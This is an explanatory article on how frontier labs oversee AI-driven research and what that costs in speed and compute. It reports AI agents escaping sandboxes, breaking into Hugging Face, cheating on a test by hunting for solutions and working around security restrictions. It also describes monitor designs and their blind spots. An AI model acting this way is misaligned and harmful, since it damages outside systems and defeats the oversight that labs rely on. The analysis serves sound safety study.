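# Oversight of AI research: safety and assurance against speed and cost

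## What is oversight of AI research, and what does it compete with?

Oversight of AI research means understanding how an organisation develops AI systems and using that understanding to steer, correct or stop the development. It concerns what happens inside the organisation, mostly before anyone outside can use the resulting model. It matters more in 2026 than before because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) now do much of the daily research at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. Oversight can make that work safer and give outsiders grounds for trusting it. But it also uses staff time, money and compute (chips and time on them) that a lab could otherwise use for research.

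### How a frontier lab develops a model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as a series of activities that feed back into each other. Researchers think of ideas, such as a change to a training method, and choose which to try. They design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and gathering or generating data. A small experiment may take a single command to run, but a large one requires spreading the computation over many machines and watching for signs of failure. The results then suggest further ideas. Changes that work go into the training of the next large model, which usually learns first by predicting text (pretraining) and then by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for good results (reinforcement learning). Staff may use the new model in their own work for weeks or months before the lab releases it, if the lab releases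 it at all.

At OpenAI, agents now contribute to most of these activities, though seldom to high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by October agents were putting in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. These are the company's own estimates, and they depend partly on which tasks staff chose to hand over.

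In an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Staff also credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's strongest models. But as agents take over the execution, Chan and colleagues expect people's work to shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. This verification is a form of oversight, and labs can choose how much of it to do.

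### Understanding and informed control

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which an actor understands the research process and exercises informed control over it to produce the outputs it wants, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. An actor can understand the process well while exercising little control over it, or the reverse.

An incident at OpenAI illustrates the difference. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it should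 have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI detected the problem early but was late to control it. It has since built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, though a person or another system must still make that decision.

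The opposite failure is harder to spot. A researcher who approves every change an agent proposes without being able to follow the changes can refuse one, but has no basis for doing so. For this reason, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, ask developers to fully understand, not just know the facts about, how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe. They also ask developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. If agents' results become harder for people to follow, as Chan and colleagues think they might, oversight could weaken even while every approval step stays in place.

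Oversight differs from safety research, which is work that makes models less likely to cause harm. A lab could do a lot of safety research and still do little to monitor its own agents. Safety researchers invent many of the tools that overseers use, but their own projects need oversight too. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents with misaligned goals could falsify the results of safety experiments or insert bugs into the code.

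Safeguards on released products are also separate from oversight of AI research. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on later testing, the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. The agents were running under reduced safeguards because they were part of an internal test. Government testing once had a similar gap. In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues noted that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no mechanism for tracking those labs used internally for research.

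### The main forms of oversight

**Human review** is the most familiar form of oversight. A researcher reads an agent's code, checks its analysis or inspects the data it has prepared. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need this review because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. People can also review the data used to train a model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines OpenAI proposed in September, which recommend that agents clean the training datasets and that people then check them by hand.

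**Automated monitors** watch activity that people could not read in full. In the layered system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), small detectors look for patterns in a model's internal activity, a reviewer model examines that model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can read the whole transcript to judge whether a person should step in. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through the expanded system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what it had to catch.

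**Permissions and approval gates** determine what an agent may do without asking and which work must wait for approval. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs list the actions their AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. At OpenAI, every research job must be registered with Control Room, and a job that involves agents needs an approved safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the software that runs the model checks the job's identifier before generating any output, and generates none if someone has withdrawn the job's authorisation.

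**Restricted research environments** limit the damage an agent can do, whatever it attempts. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would train its most advanced models without access to the open internet, and would give them a large indexed collection of saved web pages and simulated online environments instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that isolation was worth its operational burden for a company acting alone. He argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI's arrangement seems narrower than the one Adler had in mind, since it cuts off the models in training from the live internet but not the staff.

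**External assessment** brings in people who do not work for the lab. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026, with access to internal code, documents and staff. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic also revealed new vulnerabilities, though METR (2026) judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

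**Pauses** stop some of the work while staff find out what went wrong or strengthen the other measures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a much smaller pause, in which OpenAI withdrew its own staff's access to an unreleased model after the model worked around security restrictions. The company wrote new tests based on those failures, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

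### Safety, assurance, productivity and money

These measures affect four things that are easy to confuse. Safety here means how unlikely the research process is to cause harm. Assurance is justified confidence in that safety, especially among people outside the team or company. Research productivity is research progress per unit of time, staff and compute. Numbers of experiments or lines of code are only proxies for it. Financial cost is what the lab spends on reviewers, chips and tools.

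A process can be safe without outsiders having good reason to believe it is safe. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what it removed. If every patch works, the research is safer than it was, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. Having independent assessors check the patches would raise assurance even if they found nothing left to fix.

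The financial cost of oversight can also differ from the delay it causes. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session and ask the user to review it. The review may cost a few minutes of salary, but if the alert comes in the evening, an agent that could have worked through the night may sit idle until morning. In October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once. The company's research monitoring is almost the opposite. It is expensive, using compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it), but most of the work can continue while the monitor runs. Even so, a chip that is running a monitor can't run an experiment, so monitoring will still slow research somewhat at a lab that can't buy more chips.

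Some measures affect several of the four at once. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the September incident led OpenAI to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also relays the company's view that its safety cases slow down releases but add to its confidence in proceeding. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who wrote that the withdrawal of the company's long-running model came "at expense to internal acceleration". Oversight can also help productivity, since a reviewer who finds a faulty experiment early may save the team weeks of building on it.

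### The older idea of an alignment tax

People in AI safety were discussing the "alignment tax" long before agents did much research. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a page on a discussion forum, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it behaves as intended) relative to the cost of an unaligned alternative. Around the end of 2022 Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra compute needed to make up the loss, so a model that must always answer twice and keep the better answer has a tax of 100%. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

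Leike was mostly concerned with the cost of making an aligned product. Customers can compare an aligned model with a rival's, and Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Overseeing research adds to the cost of the research process, and two labs could sell equally good models even if only one of them had watched its agents closely. Oversight therefore has no close counterpart to the performance tax. It does take effort and cause delay, as alignment does, but in a different way. Leike observed that most of the development cost of aligning a model did not depend on the model's size. The cost of monitoring research, however, rises with the amount of work agents do, including work on projects that never become products. Competition still matters, mainly because a lab that oversees less may be able to release sooner.

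None of this determines how much oversight is enough. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that oversight could improve safety and provide assurance, but could also reduce research productivity or cost money, and that different actors could prefer different trade-offs. To avoid this problem, they study changes in how much oversight research needs rather than the absolute level. The labs already disagree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The two companies may have faced different risks or weighed similar risks differently, and there is no agreed standard for judging which of them had enough oversight.

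## What does oversight buy in safety and in assurance?

Oversight can reduce harm at several points. Approval gates and restricted environments can keep an agent from taking a harmful action. If the agent takes it anyway, a monitor may alert staff in time to stop it. A reviewer may also find a flaw, such as a mistake in a training dataset, before anyone builds on it. Assurance is a separate benefit and depends on what people outside the team can check.

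### Prevention and deterrence

While a model is still in training, OpenAI relies heavily on restricting what it can reach, because staff can't yet count on it to behave well. The company keeps its research systems off the live internet and separates each job from the computer it runs on, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Teams of the company's strongest models try to break out, which helps staff find weaknesses in the barriers.

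Prevention can be very effective, but it sometimes conflicts with the purpose of the research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during a cybersecurity exercise. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But to measure the most a model can do, a lab has to switch some safeguards off, as OpenAI did in July, and then rely on other measures to catch agents that misbehave.

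Oversight also affects how carefully people work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions put more effort into checking and deferred less to automation. Bodkin et al. expect researchers to pay closer attention to what their agents produce if they know an auditor might question them.

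AI agents are harder to deter because a model that loses reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop it. For this reason, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), an article in Spanish. The company gives up a chance to discourage the behaviour so that its monitors can keep detecting it.

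### Why delay matters as much as the detection rate

A monitor's detection rate alone is a poor guide to how much safety it provides, because catching misbehaviour prevents harm only if someone acts before the damage is done. If a monitor catches a share *p* of harmful episodes and staff can stop a share *q* of those in time, the share prevented is *p* × *q*. With invented figures, a monitor that catches 95% of episodes but raises half of its alerts too late prevents 47.5% of them, while one that catches 70% and always alerts staff in time prevents 70%.

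The delay consists of the wait for the next check, the time the system takes to investigate, the time before a person sees the alert, and the time that person takes to decide. For its most advanced training runs, OpenAI checks an agent's activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

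OpenAI's most urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, Diario TI reports, but only those from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. OpenAI gets too many false alarms to do the same for all its other work. False alarms can therefore reduce safety as well as take up staff time, because they limit how quickly people can respond to real ones.

Rules for responding to alerts can shorten the delay further. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's responders must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. By late October, the company was also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody had dismissed a critical alert in that time.

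### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They looked for the solutions instead of working them out and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July and breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

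Hugging Face's own security team and agents, rather than OpenAI, detected and contained the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led to its own response on 19 July, 11 days after the intruding agents first reached the internet, and linked it to the breach the next day.

There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent access the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on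 the public internet again the next day.

Diario TI reports that during these tests OpenAI did not run the behavioural monitors it used elsewhere, so the warnings came from ordinary security tools and staff. In June OpenAI detected the activity, investigated it and let it continue. A higher detection rate would not have changed that decision, though better monitors might have made it clearer how serious the situation was.

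### What the replay and the September case show

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, about ten days earlier than the alert that had led to the company's response in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as believing that its responders would have had time to interrupt the activity well before the agents accessed external services.

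The replay is good evidence that the expanded system can recognise this episode, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise the next one, because OpenAI expanded the system with the benefit of hindsight. Live agents might also have tried another route after being blocked, and a replay of a fixed recording can't show whether that would have worked.

A replay also doesn't test the people who receive the alert. The on-call staff in June received an alert too, and they judged it less serious than it was. To know whether an alert at 30 minutes would have stopped the agents, we would also need to know how many false alarms the responders had dealt with that week and whether they had the authority to end the run. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also hasn't published its monitors' detection rates.

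The September case is stronger evidence because it happened during a live training run. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, and Business Today reports that this let the team investigate while the run was still going. But nobody shut the run down for more than two hours after the alert, so most of the delay came after detection.

One success can't establish a detection rate, and a monitor's own records don't include the cases it misses. As a partial remedy, OpenAI gives a fuller review to a random 5% of the activity that its first-stage detectors don't flag. If that review found three serious cases, about 60 had probably got past the detectors in total (3 ÷ 0.05). Activity from frontier training skips the detectors and goes straight to the fuller review, so this sample can't show what the review misses there. OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated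 attacks and audits its current internal traffic.

Tests and incidents have shown that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that the agents they watch can sometimes weaken them. OpenAI therefore combines monitoring with other evidence. Its *How we measure alignment* explains that fixed tests cover failures the company already knows about, but that models may recognise a test and behave differently. Watching agents do real work partly avoids this problem and can reveal new kinds of failure. But rare failures may take a long time to appear, and OpenAI's researchers may not use agents the way others do.

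### Finding flaws before others build on them

Some of the behaviour behind the July incident had developed during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken. Some received rewards after doing so, which can reinforce the behaviour. At least twice in May, OpenAI unintentionally set tasks that agents could not complete by legitimate means.

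The consequences spread beyond the original model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the intrusion and of models derived from it. If someone had noticed the impossible tasks in May, the company might have corrected them before training further models on the result. Bodkin and colleagues argue more generally that a flaw in a trained model is expensive to remove, because the lab has to retrain the model, and may be impossible to detect.

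Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer examine every proposed code change. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic looked back at bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have improved on human review alone.

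The result is still retrospective and shares some of the weaknesses of OpenAI's replay. It also concerns a product rather than research. People notice a bug that takes a website down, but a bug in an experiment may produce a wrong number that everyone believes. Incident records leave out errors of that kind, so this analysis can't show what share of them the reviewer would catch. The reviewer's value also depends on how many sound changes it delays.

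A lab can improve its review and still end up with more undetected flaws if it also ships much more code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. If serious bugs had increased in proportion, a reviewer that removed a third of them would still leave more than five times as many as before (8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3). Bugs may not have increased that fast.

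### Comprehension audits

Even a well-placed assessor may have to depend on a lab's own account. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of their work at OpenAI, and METR stated in its notice that the company had fixed all the weaknesses. METR amended the notice a week later, and OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to check whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, which existing schemes do not check. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check that management processes exist, not what staff know. AI agents write most of the new code at both labs, and Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In leading open-source AI projects,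 Bodkin and colleagues found that code output had risen while the number of human review comments per line had fallen.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. It may include the work of hundreds of agents. The auditors question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, even if they did little or none of it by hand. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer the auditors' questions.

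The auditors study the code, results and decision records before telling the team about the audit, then schedule a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to fill gaps in their knowledge. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors are judging whether contributors understood the work when they approved it, so contributors must disclose anything they learned afterwards.

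Contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed. They also need to know the findings and the analysis well. They don't have to explain what inside a model causes its behavior, since researchers in general can't yet do that.

Auditors give one of three grades. A pass may come with optional recommendations. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less critical area and must close it by a deadline. A failure means the auditors found a critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in something important. The team must then pause development of the affected work, and the lab must pause the release of any system that depends on it, including internal release. If a unit fails repeatedly, the lab suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal.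 But individuals should face no disciplinary action, because people who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they do not know.

A team can pass an audit even when its work is wrong, because it can give a clear and complete explanation of an experiment that has a subtle error. Bodkin and colleagues see the audits as a complement to technical controls on agents, because the two reduce risk at different stages of the research. The assurance also depends on who runs the audits and who can read the results. The proposal favours external auditors, whom a lab would need to embed for months, but lets labs use their own staff. Reports would be confidential, though a lab could choose to publish a redacted version. Whether the auditors were external or internal, the lab's own leadership would enforce the pauses and the auditors would check that it had.

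### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can't examine every contribution, so they need to know how many to sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. A contribution picked at random passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the results are independent, *n* contributions all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the auditors find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

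To make that probability at least *d*, they need (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *d*. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *f*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient sample:

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f), rounded up to a whole number.

With a failure rate of 10%, a 90% chance of finding at least one failure requires ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9, or 22 audits. With a failure rate of 5%, it requires ln(0.1) / ln(0.95) ≈ 44.9, or 45. Bodkin and colleagues give these sample sizes for a wider range of cases:

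| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They conclude that 17 audits a quarter would be enough to reveal a widespread loss of understanding. By the same formula, if only 1% of contributions would fail an audit, it would take 230 audits to have a 90% chance of finding one. To find such rare problems, auditors would have to choose contributions they have some reason to suspect, such as large changes that received hardly any human comments.

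The calculation assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. The second assumption could easily be false. People on the same team share habits, deadlines and managers, so if one of their contributions fails, others probably would too. In an extreme case, 22 audits might cover only two teams, each of which understands either all of its work or none of it. If each team has a 10% chance of understanding none, the auditors' chance of finding a failure is only 19% (1 − 0.9²), not 90%. Spreading the sample across many teams reduces this problem.

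The figure of 22 audits also assumes that an audit always recognises poor understanding. If one in five teams that should fail passes by giving well-rehearsed answers, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 8%, and the auditors need 28 audits instead. Even if 22 independent audits all pass, outsiders can be fairly confident only that fewer than one contribution in ten would fail, not that none would.

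### Oversight that saves research time

Safety and productivity do not always conflict. An agent that steals the answers to a test breaks the rules and also ruins the test, because the score no longer measures what the researchers wanted to know. The agents' unauthorised activity in July also disrupted OpenAI's own work by overloading the internal service that supplied software to research jobs. The service became unavailable late on 4 July. Stopping the run when the alert came on 27 June would have interrupted one evaluation, but it might have prevented the outage and perhaps also the much longer pause in training that followed the breach.

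Whether a review saves time depends on how often it finds a flaw and how much work that saves. Suppose that a review takes an hour, that one experiment in 20 has a serious flaw, and that the reviewer catches half of these. If each flaw caught early saves 40 hours of later work, the average saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 hour, which equals the time the review took. An hour of review would be well worth the time before a large training run, where a mistake could waste weeks. For an experiment that anyone can rerun in ten minutes, it would be a net loss of time, and a lab would need some other reason to require it.

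## How much does oversight slow research?

There is no good overall estimate of how much oversight slows research at a frontier lab. The most direct evidence is compute data OpenAI published about a few unusual weeks in the summer of 2026. Most other evidence comes from software engineering, where changes to code are easy to count.

### Where the time goes

The most common delay is probably the wait for a reviewer. A change that takes ten minutes to review may wait a day, and the wait grows quickly as the reviewer gets busier. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer, work arriving at random and reviews of widely varying length, the average wait is *u* / (1 − *u*) times the average length of a review, where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If the reviewer is busy half the time, the average wait is the length of one review. At 90% it is nine reviews,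 and at 95% it is 19. Going from 90% to 95% takes only about 6% more work, with no new checks, and more than doubles the wait.

False alarms can hold up a large project even when the average delay per run is short. If a monitor wrongly pauses 2% of overnight runs and each paused run loses ten hours, the average loss is only 12 minutes per run (0.02 × 600). But if a team needs the results of 50 such runs before it can go on, and the false alarms are independent, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that at least one run is paused. The average therefore understates how much false alarms affect researchers who run many agents at once.

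Restricted environments delay work when staff move it in and whenever a job needs something the restrictions block. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Safety and alignment work had priority in the move to the new environments, so capability research was probably delayed more. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total for the delay.

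Pauses are the most visible way oversight slows research, but a pause can delay research by more or less time than it lasts. Staff can reduce the delay by analysing old results or training other models in the meantime. The delay can also outlast the pause, because work does not always restart as soon as the pause ends. On 18 August, four weeks after its first shutdown, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra jobs on hold until staff could move them to environments that met its newest requirements.

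### The review bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If that part used to take a share *P* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the process now takes (1 − *P*) + *P*/*s* of the time it took before. The overall speed-up is therefore:

S = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/s)

Suppose doing the work takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%. If agents do the work 8 times faster, it takes 10% of the original time, while review still takes 20%. The whole process then takes 30% of the original time, so it is only about 3.3 times faster, and review takes up two thirds of it.

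| | Doing | Review | Total time | Overall speed-up | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 20% |
| Doing 8 times faster | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 67% |
| Doing 8 times faster, review doubled | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 80% |
| Doing takes no time at all | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 100% |

Before agents, doubling the review would have lengthened a project by a fifth, from 1.0 to 1.2. After the speed-up, the same extra review lengthens it by two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.5. A check that people once barely noticed can become the main delay in a project, even though it takes no longer than before. This is also why labs are so keen to speed up review. Halving the review time in the second row would give a fivefold speed-up overall, the same as if agents did the work instantly and review time stayed the same.

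Anthropic reported that code review had already become a bottleneck within the company. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic attributes an eightfold rise in its engineers' code output to this change. The company warned that human review would become the bottleneck to AI development if people could not review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

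Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the figure should not be used directly in Amdahl's formula. In March the company polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In the example above, if the work other than review became only 4 times faster, the overall speed-up would be 2.5 and review would take up half the time.

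Amdahl's law also assumes that nothing else happens during a review, but an engineer can start on the next change while the last one waits. The delay matters less when a team has plenty of independent work, and most when the next step depends on the review's outcome, as when a large training run needs approval before it can start.

### Evidence from software companies

Studies of ordinary software firms suggest that faster coding does run into human limits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that the gains from AI coding tools shrank between the writing of code and its release. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity well below 1 means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a rough sense of scale, take a standard production function with that elasticity and equal weights:

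Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. If *A* rises to 8 and *H* stays at 1, output *Y* rises by only about 26%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, studied bottlenecks in software production using records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, says their results support the view that developers can't read code as fast as it is now produced, though the results also contradicted another of Woodruff's claims. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, also calls review the next bottleneck now that AI has made writing code faster. Review may slow research less than product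 development, because much experimental code never goes into a product and a lab can decide that some of it needs no review.

### Letting machines do the reading

Anthropic has responded to the bottleneck by automating much of its code review. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that the company's automated reviewer takes about 20 minutes on average. The share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced it, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. Automated review still takes time, but no one has to attend to it while it runs. One change to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

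The Claude Code team now tries to use as little human time as it can without causing more incidents or reverts (changes that later have to be undone). It wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. A classifier estimates the risk of each change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

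These results are encouraging, but if the number of changes exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team still reverted 20% more changes in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Reverts also count only mistakes that somebody noticed. The team was improving its automated checks at the same time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reducing human review.

At this volume, a lab could not simply go back to having people read every change. Wang reports that the number of changes to Anthropic's main shared code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. If a person spent just ten minutes on each, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people, compared with about 52 people in May.

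### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI imposed much more drastic measures than routine software reviews. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran the containers (isolated software environments) used for training. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions. According to data OpenAI published, the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

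This period included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Some work on Astra went on, but between 20 July and 6 August most of the GPUs assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning were there to test the new safety and security measures. (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation in AI research.)

OpenAI imposed a second set of restrictions on 7 August, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in the company's safety framework. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated testing environments and limited access to networks and tools. OpenAI reports that GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset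 about 85% of the fall.

Those three percentages are enough to work out how large the Astra work was. Let *A* be the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models before 7 August and *B* the GPUs allocated to the others. The rise in the others was about 85% of the fall in Astra:

0.172B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592A, so B ≈ 2.93A

Astra-class work therefore had about a quarter of the total (1 / 3.93 ≈ 25%). Its share dropped to about 11%, and the total fell by about 2% (−0.592*A* + 0.172*B* ≈ −0.089*A*, and 0.089 / 3.93 ≈ 2.3%). OpenAI moved most of the affected chips to other models within a week.

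### Why a 2% fall in compute is not a 2% fall in progress

GPU allocation measures how many chips a lab assigns to a type of work, not how much the lab learns from it. Researchers presumably had reasons for choosing the Astra experiments first, so the work that replaced them may have been less valuable. If an hour of GPU time on Astra were worth twice as much to the research as an hour on another model, the shift would have reduced the total value of the GPU time by about 14%. If the two were worth the same, the loss would be about 2%. OpenAI's data can't show which estimate is closer, and they exclude the time staff spent rebuilding their workflows.

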